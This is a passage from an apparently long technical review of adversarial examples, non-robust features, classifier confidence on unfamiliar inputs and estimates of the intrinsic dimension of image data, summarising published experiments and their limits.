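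Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the region was 6.59. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. This is five times closer than the shape of the data requires, so the error rate alone cannot explain it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

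### Curves whose labels a program can compute

People can't look at a point on a 500-dimensional sphere and judge whether an error is blatant. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) therefore introduced Squiggles, a family of datasets of 60 × 60 pixel drawings of curves. The task is to classify whether a curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a list of numbers, so the researchers could change the numbers, redraw the curve and compute its new label. They trained a 34-layer network on 66 million drawings, and it labelled 98.75% of new ones correctly.

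Attacks on the numbers stay on the manifold, and the strongest one lowered accuracy only to 94.8%. Larger changes to the numbers worked less well because they often changed the true label too or made the curve easier to classify. An attack that made very hard-to-see changes to the pixels lowered accuracy to 12.86%.

The two attacks also produced different errors. Kindermans and Staats measured how much a curve's numbers must change before its true label changes. Of the network's ordinary errors, 53% were within the smallest distance they tested from the true boundary, compared with 6% of all drawings. Errors from the on-manifold attack also tended to be near this boundary, where people find the curves ambiguous. The pixel attack worked on almost any curve, including unambiguous ones.

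In a further experiment, they added random noise to the training images, which in effect thickens the manifold until it includes small pixel changes. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose to 92.84%. They conclude that leaving the manifold explains 92% of the successful attacks. That figure is uncertain because training with noise also makes a network less likely to rely on any faint pattern that noise would hide, whether or not the pattern lies on the manifold. Training with noise has worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

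The comparison between the two attacks is stronger evidence because it relies on an exact manifold and exact labels, and it favours the off-manifold view. The gap widened at 120 × 120 pixels, where accuracy was 98.62% under the on-manifold attack but the network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks.

### Attacks on approximate manifolds

No program can draw every natural photograph, so on-manifold attacks on photographs need an approximate manifold. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, used generative models and, like Stutz and colleagues, changed a model's input numbers instead of the pixels. They compared this attack with an ordinary pixel attack on networks with different training, and measured the accuracy that remained:

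| Images | Training | Accuracy under pixel attack | Accuracy under generative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Against pixel attacks | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | Against generative attacks | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against pixel attacks | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against generative attacks | 3.21% | 26.66% |
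| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | Against pixel attacks | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| ImageNet | Against generative attacks | 0.03% | 27.53% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. For ordinarily trained networks, the table shows this only on CIFAR-10. The comparison is also uneven because the generative attack has no limit on how much it can change the pixels. More usefully, they found that training against one attack gave little or no protection against the other. This fits Stutz and colleagues' evidence that networks have separate weaknesses on and off the manifold.

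Xiao and colleagues' other attack does limit the size of the change. It approximates the manifold by the directions in which images of a class vary most. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 12% when the attack was restricted to the 500 directions with the most variation, and 22% when it was restricted to the 500 with the least. This counts against Shamir and colleagues' claim that training makes networks especially sensitive in directions that leave the manifold.

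However, both approximations are rough. If the true surface is curved and has about 30 dimensions, most of a flat 500-dimensional space lies off it. A generative model can also generate images that no camera would produce. In these experiments, "on-manifold" therefore means on the approximation, and a successful attack may exploit places where the approximation is wrong.

### Faint patterns that predict the label

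In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to patterns that classifiers learn correctly. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal is. The label y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and f is shifted so that it averages 0. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A useful non-robust feature meets only the first condition.

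Suppose a faint texture scores +0.1 on average for dogs and −0.1 for cats, and an attacker can shift the score by 0.3 without visibly changing the photograph. The texture helps classify ordinary photographs, but an attack can lower the average for dogs to −0.2, which indicates "cat". Training for accuracy alone does not penalize a network for using this texture.

To test whether attacks change such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a network assigned it to another class, and then relabelled it with that class. A dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat", so to a person every label looked wrong. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the changes had been meaningless noise that happened to fool the first network, the second should have learned nothing useful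 from them.

The new network scored 63.3% when the new classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when each class was moved to one fixed other class, for instance every dog to "cat". Guessing gives 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The 43.7% is more convincing because the visible shapes in that version are consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that relied on them would call new dogs "cat" and score close to 0.

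With random targets, visible features may still account for some of the accuracy, because a small change can contain faint traces of them. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that such traces could explain at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy in a random-target experiment. With fixed targets, the traces are too weak to outweigh the visible shapes, which would lead the classifier to the wrong label.

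Later work found similar features in biomedical images (*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, 2026). *Natural Jammers* (2026) examines unaltered test images that robust networks classify better than ordinary ones do, and attributes the ordinary networks' errors on them to non-robust features.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

The journal *Distill* published several replies to Ilyas and colleagues. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even researchers who had been sceptical replicated the findings. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, accepted the result but showed that it does not hold for every adversarial example.

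Nakkiran searched for changes to an image that make one network answer "cat" while ten others, trained on the same data from different starting weights, still answer "dog". Changes of at most 8/255 fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary adversarial examples transferred to the new network 52.1% of the time.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, with each class relabelled as the next one on the list. A network trained on the new kind of adversarial example classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly and gave 75.9% of them the shifted label, so it had learned the visible shapes and nothing from the adversarial changes. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples classified 23.7% correctly and gave 40.4% the shifted label, so it too followed the visible shapes more often than the faint patterns.

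Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Every image is all black or all white with slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Black is −1 and white is +1, so a simple rule can still classify the images correctly when every pixel changes by up to 0.9. But after a network had fitted nearly all of 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so fitting the wrong labels had caused the weakness.

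In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, but that removing a network's bugs would not be enough because the useful features would remain. They also saw the failure to transfer as support for their view, since changes that fool only one network should contain nothing that other networks have learned. The two sides therefore agree that both kinds of example exist, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes them by calling those that don't use features "adversarial bugs".

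The mechanism is still in dispute. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that adversarial examples arise because networks store more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features overlap. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features, and the overlaps add up to a strong false signal for the target class. In their view, a new network can learn from the relabelled images because the changes to those images contain mixtures of useful features. In small artificial networks, more overlap made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and only with an indirect measure of overlap.

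### Changes that alter the true class

Classifiers also make the reverse error, keeping their answer when the correct label has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated this with a network that can run backwards and that outputs both logits and many other values not used for classification. They combined the logits of one photograph with the other values of a second photograph and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but received the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and therefore the same confidence. They attribute the error to the usual training objective, which does not require the logits to use everything in an image that is relevant to its class.

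Those changes could be of any size, but *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports the same error with limited changes to MNIST digits. The paper's automatic method finds the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changes the original towards it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 of its range, 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones received a new label agreed on by at least 70% of the people who labelled that digit.

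Tramèr and colleagues gave these digits to a network proven to keep the original, correct label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Its labels matched people's on 63% of the automatic examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is valid, but it guarantees the original label even when people no longer consider that label correct.

Training for robustness can make this error more common, as Jacobsen (2019) had already reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Suppose a change of 0.3 can turn a certain 3 into a 5, while a harmless smudge changes some pixels by 0.35. A network robust only up to 0.25 may misread the smudged 3, and one robust up to 0.4 will misread the 5 as a 3. Avoiding both errors requires a distance measure that places each image closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another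 class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained to withstand large changes still did worse than an undefended one. According to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), no method had yet reduced this error without giving up robustness to ordinary attacks.

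The usual limit for photographs, 8/255, is far below 0.4 (102/255). But Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and changes of 25/255 that reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. An image can therefore be close to a training photograph of a dog and no longer show a dog, so a classifier that relies only on closeness will sometimes be wrong with high confidence.

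### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The on-manifold and off-manifold explanations both start from training that rewards only correct labels on typical data. Such training does not determine a network's output off the manifold, and it lets the network rely on fragile features of the data on the manifold. Both explanations can apply to the same image. For example, an altered photograph of a dog may combine a dog's shape with a fine texture typical of cats. If no natural photograph has both, the image is off the manifold, but the network learned from natural photographs to associate that texture with cats.

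Measuring how far adversarial examples lie from the manifold can't show whether attacks exploit useful features or arbitrary behaviour off the manifold, since random noise also moves inputs off it. It would be more informative to split each adversarial change into a part along the manifold and a part that leaves it, then test whether each part alone still fools the original network and whether a new network can learn from it in the relabelling experiment. If attacks exploit useful features, the new network should also be able to learn from the part that fools the original. If they exploit arbitrary behaviour off the manifold, the part that leaves it should cause most of the errors, and the new network should learn nothing from that part.

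Nakkiran pictures an ordinary attack as the sum of a feature component along the manifold and a random component off it, and tried to keep only the random one. The experiment comes close, but it used other networks to separate the components rather than the manifold itself. Ordinary attacks transferred between networks 52.1% of the time. Leftover starting weights can't explain why the same change fools both networks, because those weights differ from one network to the next.

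Kindermans and Staats split the adversarial changes for their noise-trained network, and the part that left the manifold accounted for most of the effect. However, they had designed the curves to avoid misleading correlations, so the data contained few fragile clues for the network to exploit. They suggest adding one by drawing crossing and non-crossing curves from slightly different distributions. Researchers could then run both tests on data where they know the manifold, the true labels and the fragile clue.

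## How confidence changes as inputs move away from the training data

On average, classifiers are less confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. Yet it is easy to find images that people can't recognise and that a classifier labels with near certainty. These findings are compatible because they concern different inputs. Whether a classifier should be unsure about unfamiliar inputs depends partly on one's goals.

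### Average confidence on unfamiliar images

The simplest measurement is to average a classifier's confidence on images from another source, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did in 2016. Their CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 72% confidence on photographs of scenes and 77% on random noise. Both figures are far above the 10% of an even split over ten classes, but below the 80% it averaged on CIFAR-10 images it got wrong. Confidence therefore distinguished these inputs from CIFAR-10 images well, with an AUROC of 0.95 for the scenes and 0.97 for the noise. It worked much worse on inputs close to the training data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text averaged 93% confidence on words from weblogs, and the AUROC was only 0.61.

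Hein and colleagues made similar measurements in 2018 with four image classifiers. They produced noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast. They also optimised each noise image for high confidence, changing each value by at most 0.3 of its range. The table shows average confidence:

| Training data | New images of the same kind | Images from other collections | Noise | Optimised noise |
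|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.991 | 0.492 to 0.821 | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.980 | 0.722 to 0.732 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.738 to 0.800 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.751 | 0.531 to 0.592 | 0.614 | 1.000 |

Confidence did not fall steadily as the images looked stranger to people. The CIFAR-10 classifier was more confident about noise than about photographs of classrooms, which had the lowest average confidence, 0.738. The digit classifier was less confident about noise, averaging 0.463, than about handwritten letters, which share many strokes with digits and averaged 0.821. The result also depends on the network and the type of noise, since Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier averaged 0.91 on the noise they used.

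Lower average confidence on noise doesn't guarantee good detection either. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was only slightly more confident on noise than Hendrycks and Gimpel's, but its AUROC for detecting noise was 0.83 instead of 0.97. The confidence threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepted 82% of the noise.

These networks are old, and newer ones can be far more confident on familiar images. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on preventing others from copying a classifier through its outputs, reports a median confidence above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10. For such a classifier, an unfamiliar image with a confidence of 0.999 would seem almost certain but still rank below more than half of the familiar ones.

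Some familiar images still receive much lower confidence, which limits how high a detector's threshold can be. On the three benchmarks in *ADS-C*, 13.4%, 9.4% and 2.4% of inputs had a margin of less than one log-unit. The most probable class was therefore less than 2.72 times as probable as the runner-up, so confidence was below 0.73. To accept 95% of familiar images on the first two benchmarks, a detector needs a threshold below 0.73, so it would also accept an unfamiliar image with a confidence of 0.8.

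### Unrecognisable images with near-certain labels

The best-known evidence of overconfidence comes from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They evolved "fooling images" that people can't recognise but a network labels confidently. For each class, their program kept the image that the network had labelled with the highest confidence so far. It repeatedly copied one of these images, changed the copy at random, and replaced the kept image in any class where the copy scored higher. One version of the program changed pixels independently and produced images like television static. The other changed a formula that draws regular patterns.

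The static and patterned images both reached a median confidence of 99.99% on a digit classifier within 200 generations. On AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, the patterned images reached a median of 88.11%, similar to the confidence for natural photographs. The static images were much harder to optimise. Their median was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence.

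The patterned images often contained something typical of the class. The "baseball", for example, had red stitching on a white background. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that a classifier only has to learn what separates the known classes, since stitching may be enough to rule out the other 999. Images for the many dog and cat classes had unusually low confidence. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a pattern typical of one breed also matches related breeds, so the softmax divides the probability among them. Alternatively, the network may have been less overfitted to dogs and cats because it was trained on more images of them.

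In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) found a similar problem in networks more accurate than AlexNet, which misclassified over 40% of ordinary test photographs. Borji made large changes to photographs while keeping the network's prediction at the original, correct label. A CIFAR-10 network with 93.5% accuracy remained almost 100% confident on images that five volunteers labelled correctly only 8% of the time. The 8% is imprecise with so few volunteers, but they chose "cannot tell" for 83% of these images. A small vision transformer and a 152-layer ImageNet network also remained confident on such images.

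The altered images kept some information from the original photographs. A second CIFAR-10 network still gave 48.5% of them their original label, compared with 14.5% when random noise of the same size replaced the optimised change. On ImageNet, a second network kept the label for only about 10% of the altered images, and for none when the changes were larger. The high confidence on ImageNet was therefore mostly specific to the network Borji had optimised the images against.

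Classifiers can also assign wrong labels with high confidence to natural images. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected unaltered photographs that a 50-layer network got wrong. Their first collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs of classes the network was trained to recognize, so it tests covariate shift. In one, a candle was labeled "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contained no pumpkin or carved face. Another network, not used to choose the photographs, classified about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with roughly 90% of ordinary photographs of the same classes.

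The second collection, ImageNet-O, has 2,000 photographs that the 50-layer network had classified with high confidence even though they belonged to none of its training classes. Hendrycks and colleagues mixed them with 10,000 photographs from the training classes and used each network's confidence to detect the OOD images. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which for a random detector equals the share of OOD images, here 16.7%. Networks of several sizes and designs scored between about 16% and 21%, with larger networks doing slightly better.

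These results are a poor guide to how common such errors are, because the researchers selected the images. For the dragonfly class of ImageNet-A, they started with 81,413 photographs and kept 80, though they could have kept hundreds more. ImageNet-O also shares a weakness with ImageNet-OOD, since the larger collection used to pretrain some networks already includes its classes.

### Drift towards the best constant guess

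Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's predictions often drift towards the "optimal constant solution" as inputs become more unfamiliar. This is the single prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input.

A classifier's best constant prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. If nine out of ten training photographs show dogs, always predicting "dog" with a probability of 0.9 gives an average loss of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33, while always predicting 0.5 gives 0.69. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction gives each class a probability of 0.1, so a classifier that drifts towards it approaches maximum uncertainty.

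Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including photographs, skin lesions, faces and product reviews. The shifted inputs included corrupted CIFAR-10 images and sketches of ImageNet classes. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The classifier scored 0.5 if it couldn't tell them apart and 1 if it always could. The network's predictions were generally closer to the best constant guess when this score was higher. This held for convolutional networks on images and a transformer on text, and both for networks that predict classes and for those that predict numbers.

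The breadth of these results makes them hard to dismiss, but they have little bearing on the aeroplane, because all the shifts were covariate shifts, in which the correct answer was still among the known ones. The product reviews are also weaker evidence than the rest, because Kang and colleagues kept only shifted reviews that the network had misclassified. Hendrycks and Gimpel had shown that networks tend to be less confident on their errors anyway, so this choice alone would move the predictions towards an even split.

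The drift can make a system cautious if the best constant guess is a cautious action. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each action, where a correct label earned 1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so the best constant guess is to abstain. As the images became noisier, this network abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier that always chose its most probable label lost more reward.

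An ordinary classifier could also abstain when its confidence is below a threshold, like the system that calls a doctor. With these rewards, the right threshold for a calibrated classifier is 0.8. Kang and colleagues used such a classifier as an upper limit on performance, but they calibrated it on the shifted images, which a real system wouldn't have in advance. Without that calibration, confidence may fall but not far enough to make the classifier abstain. The average confidence of 0.825 that Hein and colleagues measured on noise is still above the threshold.

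### How features shrink, and when they grow

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to the signal from an unfamiliar image weakening as it passes through the network. Training fits each layer's weights to the features of familiar images, which mostly vary in a few directions. An unfamiliar image produces features that point partly in other directions, and the next layer's weights respond weakly to those. Each layer also adds constants, called biases, that don't depend on the input. Once the signal is weak, the biases determine most of the output. In the trained networks, the output from the biases alone was close to the class frequencies.

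A small example shows how this affects confidence. Suppose the last hidden layer of the cat-dog classifier has two features, h₁ and h₂, and the "dog" logit minus the "cat" logit is

gap = 2h₁ − 2h₂ + b

where b is the bias. With equally many cats and dogs in training, let b be 0. A familiar dog photograph with features (2, 0) has a gap of 4 and a confidence of 0.98. If an unfamiliar image produces features in the same direction but a quarter as large, the gap is 1 and the confidence is 0.73. If the features vanish, the confidence is 0.5. If they are three times as large, the gap is 12 and the confidence is 0.999994.

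The signal can weaken further at each layer. If each of four layers passes on 60% of the signal it would for a familiar dog, only 0.6⁴, or 13%, is left. This reduces the gap to 0.52 and the confidence to 0.63.

When the training data are unbalanced, a classifier can be confident even if the features carry no signal. With nine dogs for every cat, a bias of ln 9, or 2.2, reproduces the class frequencies. A cat photograph with features (0, 2.5) has a gap of −2.8, so the classifier predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.94. As the features shrink, confidence falls to 0.5, then rises as the prediction changes to "dog", reaching 0.9 when both features are zero. A medical classifier trained mostly on healthy patients could therefore move towards a confident prediction of "healthy" for a patient with an unknown disease. Kang and colleagues' finding implies low confidence only when the training classes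 are reasonably balanced.

Measurements support the main steps of the explanation. In networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10, the signal in the later layers weakened as researchers rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs. The signal also weakened in an ImageNet network tested on sketches and artistic renditions. The accompanying theorem gives weaker support. It covers deep ReLU networks with two classes, in which training leads each layer to transmit signals in almost a single direction. It proves that inputs whose features do not align with that direction produce small outputs, but it does not prove that unfamiliar inputs have such features.

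Kang and colleagues report that adversarial examples are an exception. Digits altered by a standard attack produced larger features than the originals, and the network's predictions moved away from the best constant guess. They suggest that the attack aligns the features with the network's weights. Hein and colleagues had found an average confidence of 1.000 on adversarial examples for CIFAR-10. Ranking by confidence gave an AUROC of 0.034, which means that an adversarial example ranked above an ordinary test image about 97% of the time.

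Another exception arose without an attacker, in a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. The network behaved as expected when the researchers blurred the photographs, but adding impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, made its features larger and its age estimates higher. The network may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the effect of a corruption depends on whether it resembles something the network responds to, and how severe the corruption looks doesn't reliably predict that.

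### Averages, searches and scaling

Most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing average confidence with the confidence found by a search. If one noise image in 10,000 receives 99% confidence, it raises the average by less than 0.0001, but a search may still find it. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 0.825 on noise images and 1.000 after they optimised the same images to raise it. Such searches succeed easily because the set of images with confidence above 0.9 extends in nearly every direction of the input space, as Salvatore and colleagues found. The average is the relevant measure for a camera that sometimes photographs strange objects, but search results are needed when someone is trying to deceive the system.

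The second difference is between changing an image's content and enlarging its values. In the example with four layers, the network's confidence on the unfamiliar image was 0.63. If the earlier layers are ReLU layers without biases, multiplying the input by eight also multiplies the features by eight. The remaining 13% of the signal becomes 104%, and the confidence returns to 0.98. The same network can therefore lose confidence when an image's content changes and gain it when the values grow. The theorem about high confidence far from the data covers only growth in the values.

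Scaling up the values in noise images pushes most pixels out of the valid range, so Hein and colleagues also clipped the scaled images, setting every value above the maximum back to it. On CIFAR-10, 99.9% of the clipped images still received over 95% confidence, so keeping pixel values within the valid range doesn't prevent high confidence. But these images are unusual, because at the median scaling factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum and leaves a mostly white picture with scattered specks.

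Rocha and colleagues argue that which of the two patterns occurs depends on the type of network. They expect outputs to keep growing in networks that predict numbers and have no normalisation, and to settle near a constant in networks with a softmax, normalisation layers or high-dimensional inputs. They consider settling more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to question a plausible constant than an absurdly large number.

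A softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, but one of them can still approach 1 as the logits grow. The high-confidence theorem holds in any number of dimensions. Normalisation can't be the main cause of the drift, because Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and neither.

Kang and colleagues leave open which properties of unfamiliar inputs determine whether predictions drift. Researchers could investigate this by training the same network with and without normalisation, on balanced and unbalanced classes, and separately varying the content, scale and optimisation of the inputs. They would record the size of the features and the confidence for each input, and report the highest values as well as the averages. Using unbalanced classes would let them distinguish drift towards the class frequencies from drift towards an even split.

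Such an experiment should also change the features directly. If confidence falls because the features shrink, enlarging an unfamiliar image's features to their usual size, without changing their direction, should restore confidence. Shrinking the features of an optimised noise image should remove the classifier's near certainty. If neither happens, the direction of the features matters more than their size, and the shrinkage is mainly a side effect.

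### Newer image classifiers and chat models

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared many detection scores on convolutional networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. On the transformers, the scores that best detected unfamiliar images mostly measured how much of an image's features lay outside the main directions of the training features. This suggests that the transformers' features contain signs of unfamiliarity that their confidence does not fully reflect.

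CLIP-type models compare each image with the class names and compute their confidence as a softmax over the similarities. *COOkeD* (2025) found that these models are generally better than standard classifiers at detecting far-OOD images but can be worse on near-OOD ones. On photographs of textures, an ordinary 18-layer network trained on textures clearly outperformed CLIP at near-OOD detection. It is also hard to establish which images are unfamiliar to CLIP. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) warns that the usual test classes overlap with CLIP's training data, and recommends testing on specialised images such as tissue samples and satellite pictures.

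Multimodal chat models answer questions about images in words, so a test can offer them a way to decline. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions whose fifth option was "None of the above". When they replaced the photographs with random noise, 20 open models chose that option only 54% of the time on average, ranging from 13% to 91%. One model answered "Grey" when asked about the colour of the sky, probably because skies are often grey.

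Telling the models to rely strictly on visual evidence raised the average to 66%, but one model's rate fell from 71% to 6%. The results therefore depend heavily on the model and the wording. They also include only the models' answers, not their confidence, and with five options, a model may assign its answer a probability of little more than 20%.

Tong and colleagues tested newer proprietary models on real photographs instead of noise. When none of the four specific answers was right, the two best models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash, chose "None of the above" 52% of the time, and GPT-5 chose it 38% of the time. In a smaller comparison where people and models answered the same questions, people chose it 67.5% of the time and the best model 52.5%, although several models were better than people at identifying the right answer when it was listed. The photographs were ordinary, so this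 test concerns unfamiliar answers more than unfamiliar images. The cat-dog classifier faced a similar problem with the aeroplane, but it had no way to answer "neither".

A chat model's confidence can mean either the probability it assigns to the words of its answer or the percentage it states when asked. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) found that the two can differ widely, and that models were often at least 95% confident in wrong answers. The stated percentage may also stay the same when an input image gets worse. In an example from *Know What You do not Know* (2025), the older model GPT-4V correctly identified a tag on an animal's ear and stated 95% confidence. After the researchers added a little noise to the photograph, the model answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

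## Whether distance from the data can be defined and measured

How far an image lies from the training data has so far depended on the measure researchers chose. Hein and colleagues used pixel-by-pixel distance, Kang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell new images from old ones, and Stutz and colleagues searched for the nearest letter that their program could generate. The general claims, that confidence should fall far from the data and that adversarial examples leave the manifold, require a measure that works for any image. The main candidates are distance from the surface on which the data lie and probability density.

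### Distance from a surface

If all the data lay exactly on a known smooth surface, an image's distance from the data could be its distance from the nearest point of that surface. But the nearest point isn't always unique, since the centre of a circle is equally far from every point on the circle. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, use the term "reach" for the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the surface. A circle's reach is its radius, and a tightly folded surface has a small reach. Beyond the reach, one can still measure an input's distance from the surface, but it may be impossible to tell which natural image the input came from.

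Real photographs also contain noise, so the data form a thin shell around the surface. Suppose the noise in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values has a standard deviation of 1/255. Nearly all directions lead off the surface, so the image lies about √3,072 / 255 = 0.22 away from it. Because the separate errors average out, almost every photograph lies within 0.01 of that distance.

An attack that changes every value by 8/255 moves an image by 1.74, so anyone who knew the surface could easily tell the attack from the noise. But a photograph without any noise, at a distance of 0 from the surface, would be just as unusual as the attacked one, even though nobody would call it far from the data.

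### Testing whether the surface exists

Any finite set of images lies on some surface, because a curve with enough bends can pass through all of them. The manifold hypothesis is therefore trivial unless it limits how large and how sharply bent the surface may be. Fefferman and colleagues' test takes as inputs a dimension d, a maximum volume V, a minimum reach τ and a tolerated average squared distance ε between the data and the surface. From random samples, their algorithm reports either that a surface exists within slightly looser limits or that none exists within slightly stricter ones. In borderline cases, both can be true.

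The number of samples that the test needs doesn't depend on the number of pixels. It does depend heavily on d, through the quantity

N = V × (1/τᵈ + 1/(ετ)^(d/2))

With V = 1, τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, N is 204 for a two-dimensional surface and about 10²³ for a 20-dimensional one. The guarantee requires more than N samples, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of samples. These are worst-case figures, so far fewer samples might be enough for real images, but CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) accordingly describes the test as a theoretical framework. As evidence from images, Fefferman and colleagues cite a study of 3 × 3 pixel patches, which lie close to a two-dimensional surface, the Klein bottle, in nine-dimensional space.

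### Estimating the number of dimensions

Most researchers skip the test and estimate the dimension directly, by counting how quickly neighbours accumulate around a point. When the radius doubles, the number of neighbours doubles on a line, quadruples on a sheet and grows 2ᵐ-fold on a surface with m dimensions. If m is large, most neighbours are therefore at almost the same distance. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the dimension at an image from the distances T₁ to Tₖ to its k nearest neighbours:

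m = 1 / (the average of log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) over j = 1, …, k − 1)

If the three nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the logarithms are 0.69 and 0.22 and the estimated dimension is 2.2. If they are at 0.90, 0.95 and 1, the estimate is 12.8. To estimate the dimension of a whole dataset, Pope and colleagues averaged 1/m over the images and inverted the result.

With k between 3 and 20, they obtained 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST digits, 9 to 19 for house numbers, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images each have 150,528 values. They checked the method on pictures of dogs from a generative network that turns 128 numbers into an image. When they let only ten of those numbers vary, so that the pictures had at most ten dimensions, the estimates were around ten. They found that a classifier needed more training images when more of the numbers varied, but not when only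 the picture size increased. The intrinsic dimension therefore seems to matter for learning, whatever its exact value.

The same paper contains evidence that the method greatly underestimates high dimensions. With 10,000 generated pictures, the estimates were between 20 and 32 whether 64 or 128 of the network's input numbers varied. Some of those inputs may not have affected the pictures, but that can't explain what happened when Pope and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 along 256 directions. The noise made the dimension at least 256, yet for k between 3 and 5, the estimates rose only from 13–21 to 20–28. With 2,560 noisy directions, they reached 136–197. An estimate of about 25 for photographs therefore can't rule out a true dimension in the hundreds.

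Pope and colleagues blame the small number of samples. Salvatore and colleagues warn that their nearest-neighbour estimates are only lower bounds unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. In 30 dimensions, halving the distance between neighbours takes about a billion (2³⁰) times as many images. No image collection is nearly large enough for this, so the estimates describe the data only at the fairly coarse scale of the distances between neighbouring images.

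A dataset's intrinsic dimension can depend on the scale at which it is measured. A bedsheet, for example, is effectively two-dimensional except at scales smaller than its thickness, where it has three dimensions. CIFAR-10 might have 30 dimensions at the scale of variation in pose and lighting, but all 3,072 dimensions of pixel space at the scale of camera noise.

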